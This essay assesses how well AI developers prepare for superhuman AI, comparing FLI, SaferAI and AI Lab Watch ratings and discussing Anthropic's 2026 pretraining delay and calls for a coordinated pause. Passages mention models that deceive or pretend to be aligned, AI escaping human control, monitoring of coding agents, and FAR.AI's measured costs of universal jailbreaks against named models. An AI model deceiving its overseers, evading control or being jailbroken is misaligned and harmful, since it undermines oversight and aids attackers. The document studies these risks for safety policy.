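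Anthropic's account of its influence suggests that the chance of rivals copying a pause is not negligible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies copy responsible practices because job candidates and customers reward them, and calls these effects very strong. The effect may be weaker for a pause, because a company gives up far more by copying a pause than by copying a new kind of safety test. Still, a company that expects rivals to copy its other responsible practices needs a reason to expect that they won't copy a pause.

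Companies also care about their position relative to rivals, as well as the total risk. Suppose each values being ahead of a paused rival as much as a six-point fall in risk, and dislikes falling behind by the same amount. In the case where a lone pause helps, if the rival pauses, a company's loss is 7 − 6 = 1 if it continues and 2 if it pauses too. If the rival continues, the company's loss is 10 if it continues and 7 + 6 = 13 if it pauses. Each company does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would prefer both pausing to both continuing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison.

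A company may have a commercial reason to continue development even when pausing alone would make the world safer. It also has an incentive to believe that a lone pause would backfire, because continuing would then serve both its own interests and the public's. Anthropic's argument may still be right, but this incentive is a good reason to have someone else check it.

### Calls for a coordinated pause in 2026

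In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause, but no company promised to stop first. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such call depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical and verifiable terms.

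The calls also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Suppose a Chinese developer's model broke into another company's computers during a test. One government might think this justified a worldwide pause, while another might consider it an ordinary security failure. If governments agreed to a pause, each company would want to know what it had to prove before it could resume. Without an agreed judge, any company could claim that the conditions had or had not been met, whichever suited it.

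Anthropic suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for an agreement on AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, which found the proposal short on specifics. Inspectors can count missiles, but the parties to an AI agreement would first have to agree on whether to count chips, training runs or something else. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

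In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They noted that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They did not yet ask anyone to pause.

In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he now wanted more time. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he had thought developers could do little with the extra time, because the models were too weak to show how powerful AI might go wrong. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these failures directly. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

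Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, the second is coordination among companies in democracies, and the third is coordination among governments worldwide. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first. Amodei specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The evaluators could still matter a great deal for any later pause, because an agreement to stop is worth little unless someone can check that the others have stopped.

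Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to regulate the speed of the AI race. Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning that race and that the industry should not police itself.

By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The law would resemble Anthropic's 2023 promise, except that it would bind every company. It would remove the main objection to pausing alone, at least among American companies.

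### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given how close the American companies are to one another.

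Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The gain is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have and use what they learn once pretraining starts.

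The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model if it applies throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. It then delays full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delays accumulate because each AI system starts helping to build its successor later. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated a similar delay to superintelligence, 37 days, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. This is limited confirmation because they also used the AI Futures Project's model.

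| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence |

Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock calculate 126 days for a 60-day wait, but even that would be only about a third of the shorter period he hoped for in September. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is no substitute for stopping the car.

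The estimated gain of two to three days is a strong objection to calling the delay a slowdown of AI, but gaining time for the world was not Anthropic's main stated purpose. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal or less likely to develop bad aims, the delay will have reduced the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

### Whether a voluntary delay counts

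The delay came just after Anthropic announced that it had crossed one of its own thresholds. Under the July version of the policy, the automated research threshold is met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research seems to be doubling the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress, at the old rate, in one year. For example, if developers used to make training nine times more effective in a year, they would now have to make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

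METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the automated research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this statement on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold.

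Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to stop development if a model's capabilities outpaced the required safeguards. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold triggers requirements such as closer record-keeping, but Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei presented it as a choice to meet a higher standard and did not connect it to the threshold.

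SaferAI would give no marks for a delay that no framework requires. FLI's reviewers have more freedom and could reasonably count the delay as evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up some of its lead. They could do the same for OpenAI, which also stopped some training in 2026. But FLI asks for clear criteria for halting, and a single delay doesn't provide any. Outsiders still can't tell how poor Anthropic's security or alignment would have to be before it delayed the next model, or what would make it extend this delay beyond January.

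Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about an earlier round of slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that ad hoc decisions were not enough: "We need predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier." Predictability matters partly because developers are racing each other. In the two-company example, a rival is more likely to follow a pause if it knows in advance when the pause will start and what will end it.

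The raters' demand is not very hard to meet in this case. Anthropic evidently had some standard in mind when it decided that its alignment and security weren't good enough for the next model. It could publish that standard without the most sensitive security details, name the person or body that decides whether a model meets it, and let the embedded evaluators confirm the result before training resumes. If it promised to delay for up to six weeks whenever a model falls short, each delay would be no longer than the one it has just chosen. Amodei says Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time.

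## Large differences between companies under a low ceiling

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta made safety promises that they later weakened, while four of the nine companies in the FLI index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) have not published a safety framework. Differences between companies are this large across most of the index, but they are much smaller in the domain that deals with superhuman AI.

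### The spread in each domain

The table gives the grades from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 scorecard. The last row shows the gap between the best and worst grades, in grade points.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
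| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Range | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Grades vary most in governance, from a B to an F. Information sharing grades range from a B+ to a D-, and it is the only domain that no company failed. Existential safety grades range only from a D+ to an F, less than half the range in governance. Each letter covers a band of scores, so these ranges are approximate, but the governance range must be more than 2.3 points and the existential safety range must be less than 1.7.

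A company can do much of what the panel rewards in governance and information sharing just by deciding to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its legal purpose includes benefiting humanity as well as making a profit, and an independent trust gains the power, in stages, to choose most of its board. xAI had a similar legal status but gave it up in May 2024, though it still called itself a benefit corporation in court a year later. Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model gets before a user types anything) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes its specification, xAI publishes some of its prompts, and the other six publish neither.

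The order of the companies also changes between domains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta on current harms, where one reviewer marked Meta down for a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. But both failed risk assessment, where Meta got a D+. The overall ranking averages these different orders, so a company's overall rank is a poor guide to its rank in any one domain.

### What separates the top three on existential safety

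On existential safety, the only distinction worth making is between the top three companies and the rest. The panel found no explicit strategy at the top three either and, according to the Future of Life Institute, marked them higher only for their research and support for outside researchers. The gap in grades therefore reflects this work more than planning for existential safety.

Suppose two towns lie below a dam. Neither has an evacuation plan, but one employs several hydrologists. That town is better off, because the hydrologists may spot a crack in time or help write a plan. But comparing the two towns is very little help in judging whether everyone would get out alive.

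Published research also helps companies other than the one that paid for it, which is part of the reason the raters reward it. AI Lab Watch (2025) wants companies to publish safety research so that other developers can use it. If Meta's engineers adopt a method from an Anthropic paper, Meta's models become safer, but Anthropic gets the credit in the grades. The difference in danger between their models may then be smaller than the difference in their grades, although a company that does its own research also gains expertise that others can't get from a paper.

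The leading companies' support for outside researchers is fairly modest in places. Anthropic usually gives them $1,000 in model credit, and OpenAI gives up to $1,000. Both reserve deeper access for a small number of testers. DeepSeek, which got an F, lets anyone download its models. It also releases checkpoints from partway through training, which researchers can use to study how a model develops.

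Part of OpenAI's lead comes from publishing how it monitors its own coding agents, which is closer to a plan than to research. The panel leaves this out of its explanation, so it probably overstates how much of the gap comes from research alone.

### Where the other two raters disagree

SaferAI's scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Eight of the twelve companies got 20% or less, and Stelling and colleagues gave no company 50% or more in any of their four groups of criteria. Scores vary most in governance here too, from 7% to 49%. They vary least, from 5% to 28%, in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a risk tolerance.

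AI Lab Watch rated seven companies, and six of them also appear in SaferAI's study. These are its scores as of 13 July 2025 beside SaferAI's:

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 3% |
| xAI | 16% | 3% |

The seventh company, DeepSeek, got 1%. Both raters put Anthropic first and gave nobody a good score, but they disagree about much of the order below it. SaferAI has Meta narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind about four times Meta's score. (Stelling and colleagues, who discuss the discrepancy, quote its figure for Google DeepMind as 20%.)

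Stelling and colleagues say the main reason is that they score only the frameworks. Meta's framework is more explicit about how a model could lead to a catastrophe and about monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also counts research and testing, where Google DeepMind is far ahead of Meta.

A one-point lead is too small to mean much, particularly as Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could score some passages differently, so SaferAI's result for these two companies is best read as a tie. That still conflicts with AI Lab Watch's result. Both raters gave Google DeepMind roughly 20%, but this is a coincidence, because SaferAI scored a document and AI Lab Watch scored a much wider range of work.

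The gaps between companies are also smaller when the rater looks only at documents. xAI scores nearly half as high as Anthropic in SaferAI's study, which covers only documents, but a ninth as high in AI Lab Watch's. Writing a policy is easier than following it. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

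AI Lab Watch's categories make it possible to separate present work from preparation for more capable systems:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% |
| Preventing risks from scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% |
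| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

Scheming, extreme security and planning are the categories closest to existential safety. They measure how ready a company is to catch a model that only pretends to be aligned, protect its models from the world's most capable hackers, and cope if dangerous abilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard. OpenAI and Meta have identical scores in all three, although OpenAI's overall score is more than three times Meta's. Google DeepMind scores higher than Anthropic in all three despite being six points behind overall.

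Anthropic's overall lead comes mostly from testing its models and publishing research. Those two categories contribute

0.27 × 44% + 0.14 × 68% = 21.4%

of its total of 27%. If only the three forward-looking categories counted, with their present weights, Google DeepMind would have about 10%, Anthropic 5%, and OpenAI and Meta 1% each. These figures are from mid-2025, and OpenAI would presumably score higher now that it has published its monitoring system.

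Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, calls the weights largely judgement calls and writes on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". However, Anthropic's first place does not depend much on the weights. Google DeepMind would overtake it only if the three forward-looking categories made up nearly three quarters of the total weight, instead of 39%.

### Failing companies of unequal quality

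Six companies share an F for existential safety, which makes them look more alike than they are. Suppose an examiner could mark existential safety precisely out of 100, and a D- started at 30. Company A gets 25 because it tests its models for signs of scheming and has decided who may shut one down, but has no wider plan. Company B gets 5 because it has no safety team and its founder calls the danger science fiction. Company C gets 31, so it receives a D- while A and B both receive an F, even though A's mark is much closer to C's than to B's.

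C receives a D-, while A and B each receive an F. A is only 6 marks behind C but receives 0.7 fewer grade points. B is 20 marks behind A but receives the same grade, so it could catch up with A without its grade changing. A scale like this gives the worst companies little credit for their first improvements, which may be the easiest.

The index has also given the same grade to companies that differ. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI and DeepSeek an F for existential safety, although OpenAI averaged 0.67 and DeepSeek averaged zero. In the latest edition, Meta has begun to address loss of control but gets the same F as xAI, which seems to have no meaningful safety team.

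The grading scale adds to the crowding because reviewers can't give a company less than zero. An F therefore covers both a company that lacks safeguards and one whose conduct they think adds to catastrophic risk.

Grades for existential safety therefore fall in a narrow range partly because of where the scale begins. The top company has published 46 safety papers and four companies have published none, which is a large difference. If the panel gave a C to any company with a serious research programme, the nine companies would range from a C to an F. That wider range would reflect the differences between them more fairly, but it would make the leaders look more prepared than they are.

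Finer marking at the bottom of the scale is a better solution. SaferAI uses smaller steps there than in the middle, because it takes more precision to tell a missing practice from one that barely exists. Percentages alone are not enough, since AI Lab Watch gave five of its seven companies exactly 2% for preventing risks from scheming. Written comments can also distinguish companies with the same grade, as the FLI panel's comments do for Meta.

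### What a relative lead is worth

If every company falls short of the standard, it isn't obvious that falling short by less is worth much. An example with invented numbers helps. Three companies are building systems that could escape human control. Over some period the chance of this is 1% at the most careful company, 3% at the next and 5% at the least careful. If the chances are independent and a single escape is enough for a catastrophe, the total risk is

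1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 8.8%.

| Situation | Total risk |
|---|---|
| The three companies as described | 8.8% |
| The most careful company becomes as careless as the least careful | 12.5% |
| The most careful company removes its own risk entirely | 7.9% |
| The least careful company becomes as careful as the best | 4.9% |

The careful company's lead is useful, because the total risk would be 12.5% without it. But most of the remaining risk comes from the other two companies. Making the leader perfectly safe would lower the total by less than one percentage point, while bringing the worst company up to the leader's current level would lower it by almost four. The lead would therefore reduce risk most if the other companies copied the leader.

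The example assumes that the three systems are equally capable, and real ones are not. According to the Future of Life Institute, several reviewers thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were in a race to build AI that improves itself, and that this could end in "an irreversible loss of control". These two companies have the best grades for existential safety. A company with the most powerful models and a weak plan could easily be more dangerous than a company some way behind with no plan, so a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk.

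Misuse is different because an attacker can choose which model to attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured how much four leading models differ in their resistance to misuse. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against them to look for universal jailbreaks. These are reusable tricks that get a model to answer more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. FAR.AI then estimated what finding one would cost an attacker.

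For xAI's Grok 4.5, a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked in every area, cost $58, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000. The FLI panel had given Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI the same C+ for risk assessment, so companies with the same grade for testing their models' dangers did not protect against them equally well.

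If attackers could switch models freely, the strong safeguards on Fable 5 and Sol would do little for the world as a whole, because anyone they stopped would move on to Grok. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes roughly this argument, but notes that an attacker who keeps trying may give up or attract attention. More capable models may also be able to help with attacks that weaker ones can't. The stronger safeguards therefore have some value, though less than a hundredfold difference in price suggests.

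Leading companies also show that better practice is feasible. FAR.AI based its minimum standard entirely on defences that some developers already use, so a company that falls below it can't claim that nobody knows how to do better. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about written commitments. Good practice has spread from one company to others before. The first safety framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. GovAI says these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

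Copying the leader can only bring other companies up to the leader's level, however. That level may be high in misuse prevention, but in existential safety the six failing companies would presumably get a D+ if they copied everything Anthropic does.

A public ranking may put pressure on the companies near the bottom. Stelling and colleagues cite research finding that companies often respond to public evaluations, especially if their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. Evidence from the FLI index is mixed. Between the two latest editions, Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and the company published a fuller framework, though new laws also gave it reasons to do so. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and it stopped answering the survey. The pressure is probably weakest on the company in first place, which can mention its rank without its grade.

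One of the FLI reviewers raised a related worry about "safety-washing", in which companies present their product as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. A first-place ranking can easily become a claim about safety. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) began by describing Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts. Those experts had given it a C+ overall. The article was not promotional, since it was about a reported link between Anthropic's technology and an attack on a girls' school in Iran, and it went on to say that the rest of the industry had done worse. A company's marketing department would have less reason to add the context. Semafor's report on SaferAI's scores instead led with the finding that no company, including Anthropic, was close to strong risk management.

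A relative lead can also influence what a company decides to build. Anthropic's risk reports analyze whether its models pose less risk than other developers' models, and the Future of Life Institute notes that this analysis can play a major role in a decision to go ahead. The reasoning is sound if a safer model replaces a more dangerous one, but an additional model adds to the total risk. In the example with three companies, the total risk is 8.8%, but it would be 7.9% if the most careful company stayed out. To offset the risk it adds, that company would have to bring the least careful company's risk down from 5% to about 4%, whether by setting an example, sharing its research or winning over the other company's customers.

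## How much the raters' agreement proves

Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) presented the FLI and SaferAI ratings together as two major reports with much the same message. AI Lab Watch also gave every company a low score. Agreement among the three raters strengthens the case less if they relied on the same evidence or started from the same assumptions.

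The raters' agreement is stronger evidence if they worked independently. In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI developers are badly prepared for superhuman AI. Each rater is three times as likely to give a low mark if the developers are badly prepared as if they are well prepared. One low mark should raise the reader's estimate to 75%. Three low marks from independent raters should raise it to 96%, because each mark triples the odds, taking them from 1:1 to 27:1. If the second and third raters copied the first, the estimate should stay at 75%.

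### Shared evidence and shared people

The three raters did not work independently, since FLI uses SaferAI's evidence and AI Lab Watch's list of research. Stelling and colleagues also cite AI Lab Watch when noting that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded hacking thresholds that the company had included in its draft framework but left out of the final version. All three raters rely mostly on what companies publish, so a company that describes its practices misleadingly could fool them all.

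Some of the raters have also worked together. SaferAI's Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos helped write both the method that sets SaferAI's standard and the study that scores companies against it. Campos also wrote a paper with Robert Trager, who joined FLI's panel for the latest edition. This is normal in a small field, but people who work together tend to share assumptions about what good practice is.

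The borrowed evidence doesn't explain the low grades for existential safety, though. AI Lab Watch's list contributes to only one of the four indicators, and credit for research raised the top three companies' grades. Without the list, those grades would probably have been the same or lower. FLI's own staff searched for an explicit strategy and a quantitative safety plan.

Successive editions of the index are even less independent of one another, because their panels overlap. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) reported that no company had scored above a D for existential safety in two consecutive editions. But only one of the seven latest reviewers is new, and Stuart Russell was already a panellist in 2024, when TIME quoted him as saying that companies' safety work was "not yet very effective". Another low grade from mostly the same people suggests that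 companies have not persuaded them, but it is little evidence of whether a different panel would agree.

### Similar evidence, different marks

The grades for safety frameworks show that FLI's reviewers don't just repeat SaferAI's judgement.

| Company | SaferAI's score | FLI safety frameworks grade, Winter 2025 | FLI safety frameworks grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
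| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

SaferAI gave Anthropic about a third of the available marks, while FLI's panel most recently gave it a B-. Anthropic rewrote its policy between the two assessments, but the panel had already given it a C+ under the older policy. Most of the difference probably comes from the raters' standards, since Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and FLI's reviewers seem to expect less of a framework.

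SaferAI's overall percentages only weakly support FLI's existential safety grades. Experts who looked at similar evidence thought the best frameworks were fairly respectable.

The three raters' agreement on the narrower question of loss of control is better evidence than their low overall scores, because they used different methods and all found that companies had not worked out how to control a misaligned model. In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues checked companies' policies against a list of criteria. They found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, and that companies typically described open research directions instead. FLI's reviewers made an overall judgement about companies' strategies and research. AI Lab Watch gave none of the four leading companies more than 8% for preventing risks from scheming.

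### How reliable the scores are

Stelling and colleagues accept that scoring involves judgement. They reviewed and revised the scores until few disagreements remained, and published their reasoning so that readers can challenge it.

To test whether the scoring is reliable, two people would have to score the same framework without seeing each other's marks. Stelling and colleagues report no such test. A checker who has just read someone else's reasons for a score may be inclined to accept it.

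Random disagreements would matter little, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out over 65 criteria. A consistently strict scorer would be a bigger problem. SaferAI's seven possible marks are 10 to 25 percentage points apart, so if a more generous scorer raised each of Anthropic's marks by one step, Anthropic's total would rise from 34% to at most 59%, which is still well short of SaferAI's standard. Comparisons between groups of criteria need more caution, because governance had a different scorer from the other groups. Anthropic's higher governance score could partly reflect a more generous scorer.

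FLI's grades are harder to check because the individual ones are confidential, and a D+ could hide an extreme disagreement. Three reviewers who gave a B, a D and an F would produce one, since

(3.0 + 1.0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1.33.

In that case one expert would think the company had a strong strategy and another would think it had no credible strategy. In the comments that FLI quotes, no expert calls a company's plan adequate. This suggests closer agreement, but FLI chose which comments to quote.

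Reviewers sometimes disagree. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), some found little to evaluate on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. FLI could settle much of the doubt about how closely its reviewers agree by publishing the highest and lowest grade for each company, without naming the reviewers. AI Lab Watch can't publish such a range because its scores are one person's judgement.

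### Where FLI and its reviewers stand

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on the issue it grades. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI research, which The Decoder says had no impact on the industry's pace. In October 2025 it released a statement on superintelligence, and one of the index's indicators is whether companies endorse it. The index's summary of that indicator doesn't name the organiser, but FLI calls it "our Statement on Superintelligence" in a newsletter and reports almost 65,000 signatures.

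Another indicator records whether a company answered FLI's own survey. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, which has ten indicators. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, the difference between an A and an F on these two would be

4.0 × 2 ÷ 10 = 0.8 points

in that domain, and 0.8 ÷ 6 = 0.13 points overall. That is small, but it can matter near a boundary. On the same assumption, xAI could have gained 0.07 points by answering the survey, enough to turn its overall F into a D-.

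Agreeing with FLI doesn't seem to help a company's grade for existential safety. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only head of a rated company listed in the index as having signed the statement, and Z.ai got an F. No leader at Anthropic or OpenAI has signed it, yet those two companies share the top grade. Elon Musk supported FLI early on (Kachwala, 2025, *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*) and signed the 2023 letter, but xAI failed too.

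The reviewers' own views are a more serious concern. Axios noted that several of them, including Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, share significant worries about advanced AI. Russell signed the superintelligence statement. Krueger initiated a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and the panel includes no prominent sceptic of existential risk. FLI says the reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

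The panel is varied in other ways. It includes machine learning researchers and a specialist in international governance, and its members work in the United States, Canada, Britain and China. Two of the seven, Krueger and Maharaj, belong to Mila, a research institute in Montreal.

Some leaders of Anthropic, the top-ranked company, share the reviewers' worry about extinction. Its chief executive, its president and two other co-founders signed the statement that Krueger initiated. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%, according to the Future of Life Institute.

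A worried reviewer might still set an unreasonable standard. *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (Davies, 2025) quotes Russell as wanting proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, and complaining that they instead admit it could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. Russell's limit is extremely strict, but a 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, or roughly 500,000 times his limit, and would fail even if the limit were a thousand times higher. The comparison is rough, because estimates like these often concern AI as a whole and not a single company.

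A panel that included some sceptics might have given higher grades, since somebody who thinks superhuman AI is decades away could reasonably accept a sketchy plan for now. But whether a company has published a plan at all doesn't depend on how worried the reader is. FLI has published the grading sheets its reviewers used, so a sceptic can follow the links, check for the missing strategies and regrade the companies.

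### How companies have replied

Mistral told Axios that FLI's latest edition penalises open-source efforts. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. The company also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models are a check on their power.

Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One indicator for current harms is whether a company prevents customers from disabling safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release weights, and their overall scores are more than twice Mistral's. Releasing weights doesn't stop a company from publishing a safety framework either. Mistral promised one when it signed the Seoul commitments and still hasn't produced it.

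FLI's strategy indicator covers how a company would prevent an extreme concentration of power, so Mistral could base part of an existential safety strategy on its argument about power. Mistral would also have to explain how anyone would regain control of a dangerous open model, since a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind replied to the Winter 2025 edition. OpenAI told Davies that it invests heavily in safety research, tests its models with independent experts and shares its frameworks and research. FLI's panel had credited the company for much of this. OpenAI also said it continuously strengthens its protections "to prepare for future capabilities", but didn't explain how it would control a superhuman system.

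Google DeepMind pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework, which it said had specific protocols for dealing with severe risks before they appear. This comes closer to answering the criticism, but the version in force at the time set no explicit limit on the misalignment risk the company would accept. It also said it would keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities". That is a sensible aim, but the reviewers want to see a plan before the capabilities arrive.

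xAI's reply to Reuters was "Legacy media lies", which Kachwala thought was probably automated. Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud didn't respond to Reuters at all. Meta and xAI hadn't responded to TIME about the 2024 edition either.

None of the companies that replied named a plan that FLI had missed, although this would have been the simplest way to rebut the criticism. Press statements are short and general, so the omission proves little by itself. But FLI also let companies describe their strategies in a survey, and after reading the five completed surveys, its staff still found no explicit public strategy at any company.

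### Assessments from other starting points

An earlier assessment gave companies higher marks. In October 2023, the British government recommended 42 practices for developers of advanced AI, and six companies published their safety policies the same day. A group of 15 academics and other experts compared the policies with the recommendations. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, no company met more than 82% of the recommendations.

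The ceiling of 82% was measured against a different standard from SaferAI's 34% or FLI's D+, which is how it could be so much higher even though companies had much less experience writing such policies in 2023. The government had listed practices it thought companies should already be following, whereas FLI asks for a credible way to control systems that nobody has built, so a company could do well on the government's list and still deserve a D+ from FLI.

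SaferAI's standard has some support outside the organisation. Stelling and colleagues say many of their criteria match practices that experts broadly endorsed in a 2023 survey, and that some resemble provisions in the European Union's code of practice. This makes it less likely that SaferAI invented demands to suit its own views. The evidence gives less support to FLI's strategy indicator, because FLI says the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover existential risk strategy.

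The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 doesn't grade companies. It found that most risk management was still voluntary, which is consistent with FLI's criticism but doesn't confirm it. The report also isn't entirely independent of FLI and its reviewers, since its chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed FLI's superintelligence statement and founded Mila, where two of the reviewers work.

METR, which had private data that the three raters lacked, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. The D+ grades Anthropic's preparation for future systems, so it is compatible with METR's assessment, but that assessment is a reason not to read the grade as a warning about the models people use today.

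The most independent support for the raters comes from Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, a company they criticised, who warned that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki can see research that outsiders can't, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to sound more confident than he did. Warnings can also serve a developer's interests, by making its technology seem more powerful or by encouraging rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Even so, his technical judgement didn't depend on SaferAI's criteria, AI Lab Watch's list or FLI's choice of reviewers.

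## Why no developer scores well

If the raters are roughly right that no developer is prepared for superhuman AI, four explanations are plausible. Nobody may know how to control such a system. Companies may not be doing things they could do now. They may have good plans that they don't publish. Or the first company to commit itself may be at a competitive disadvantage.

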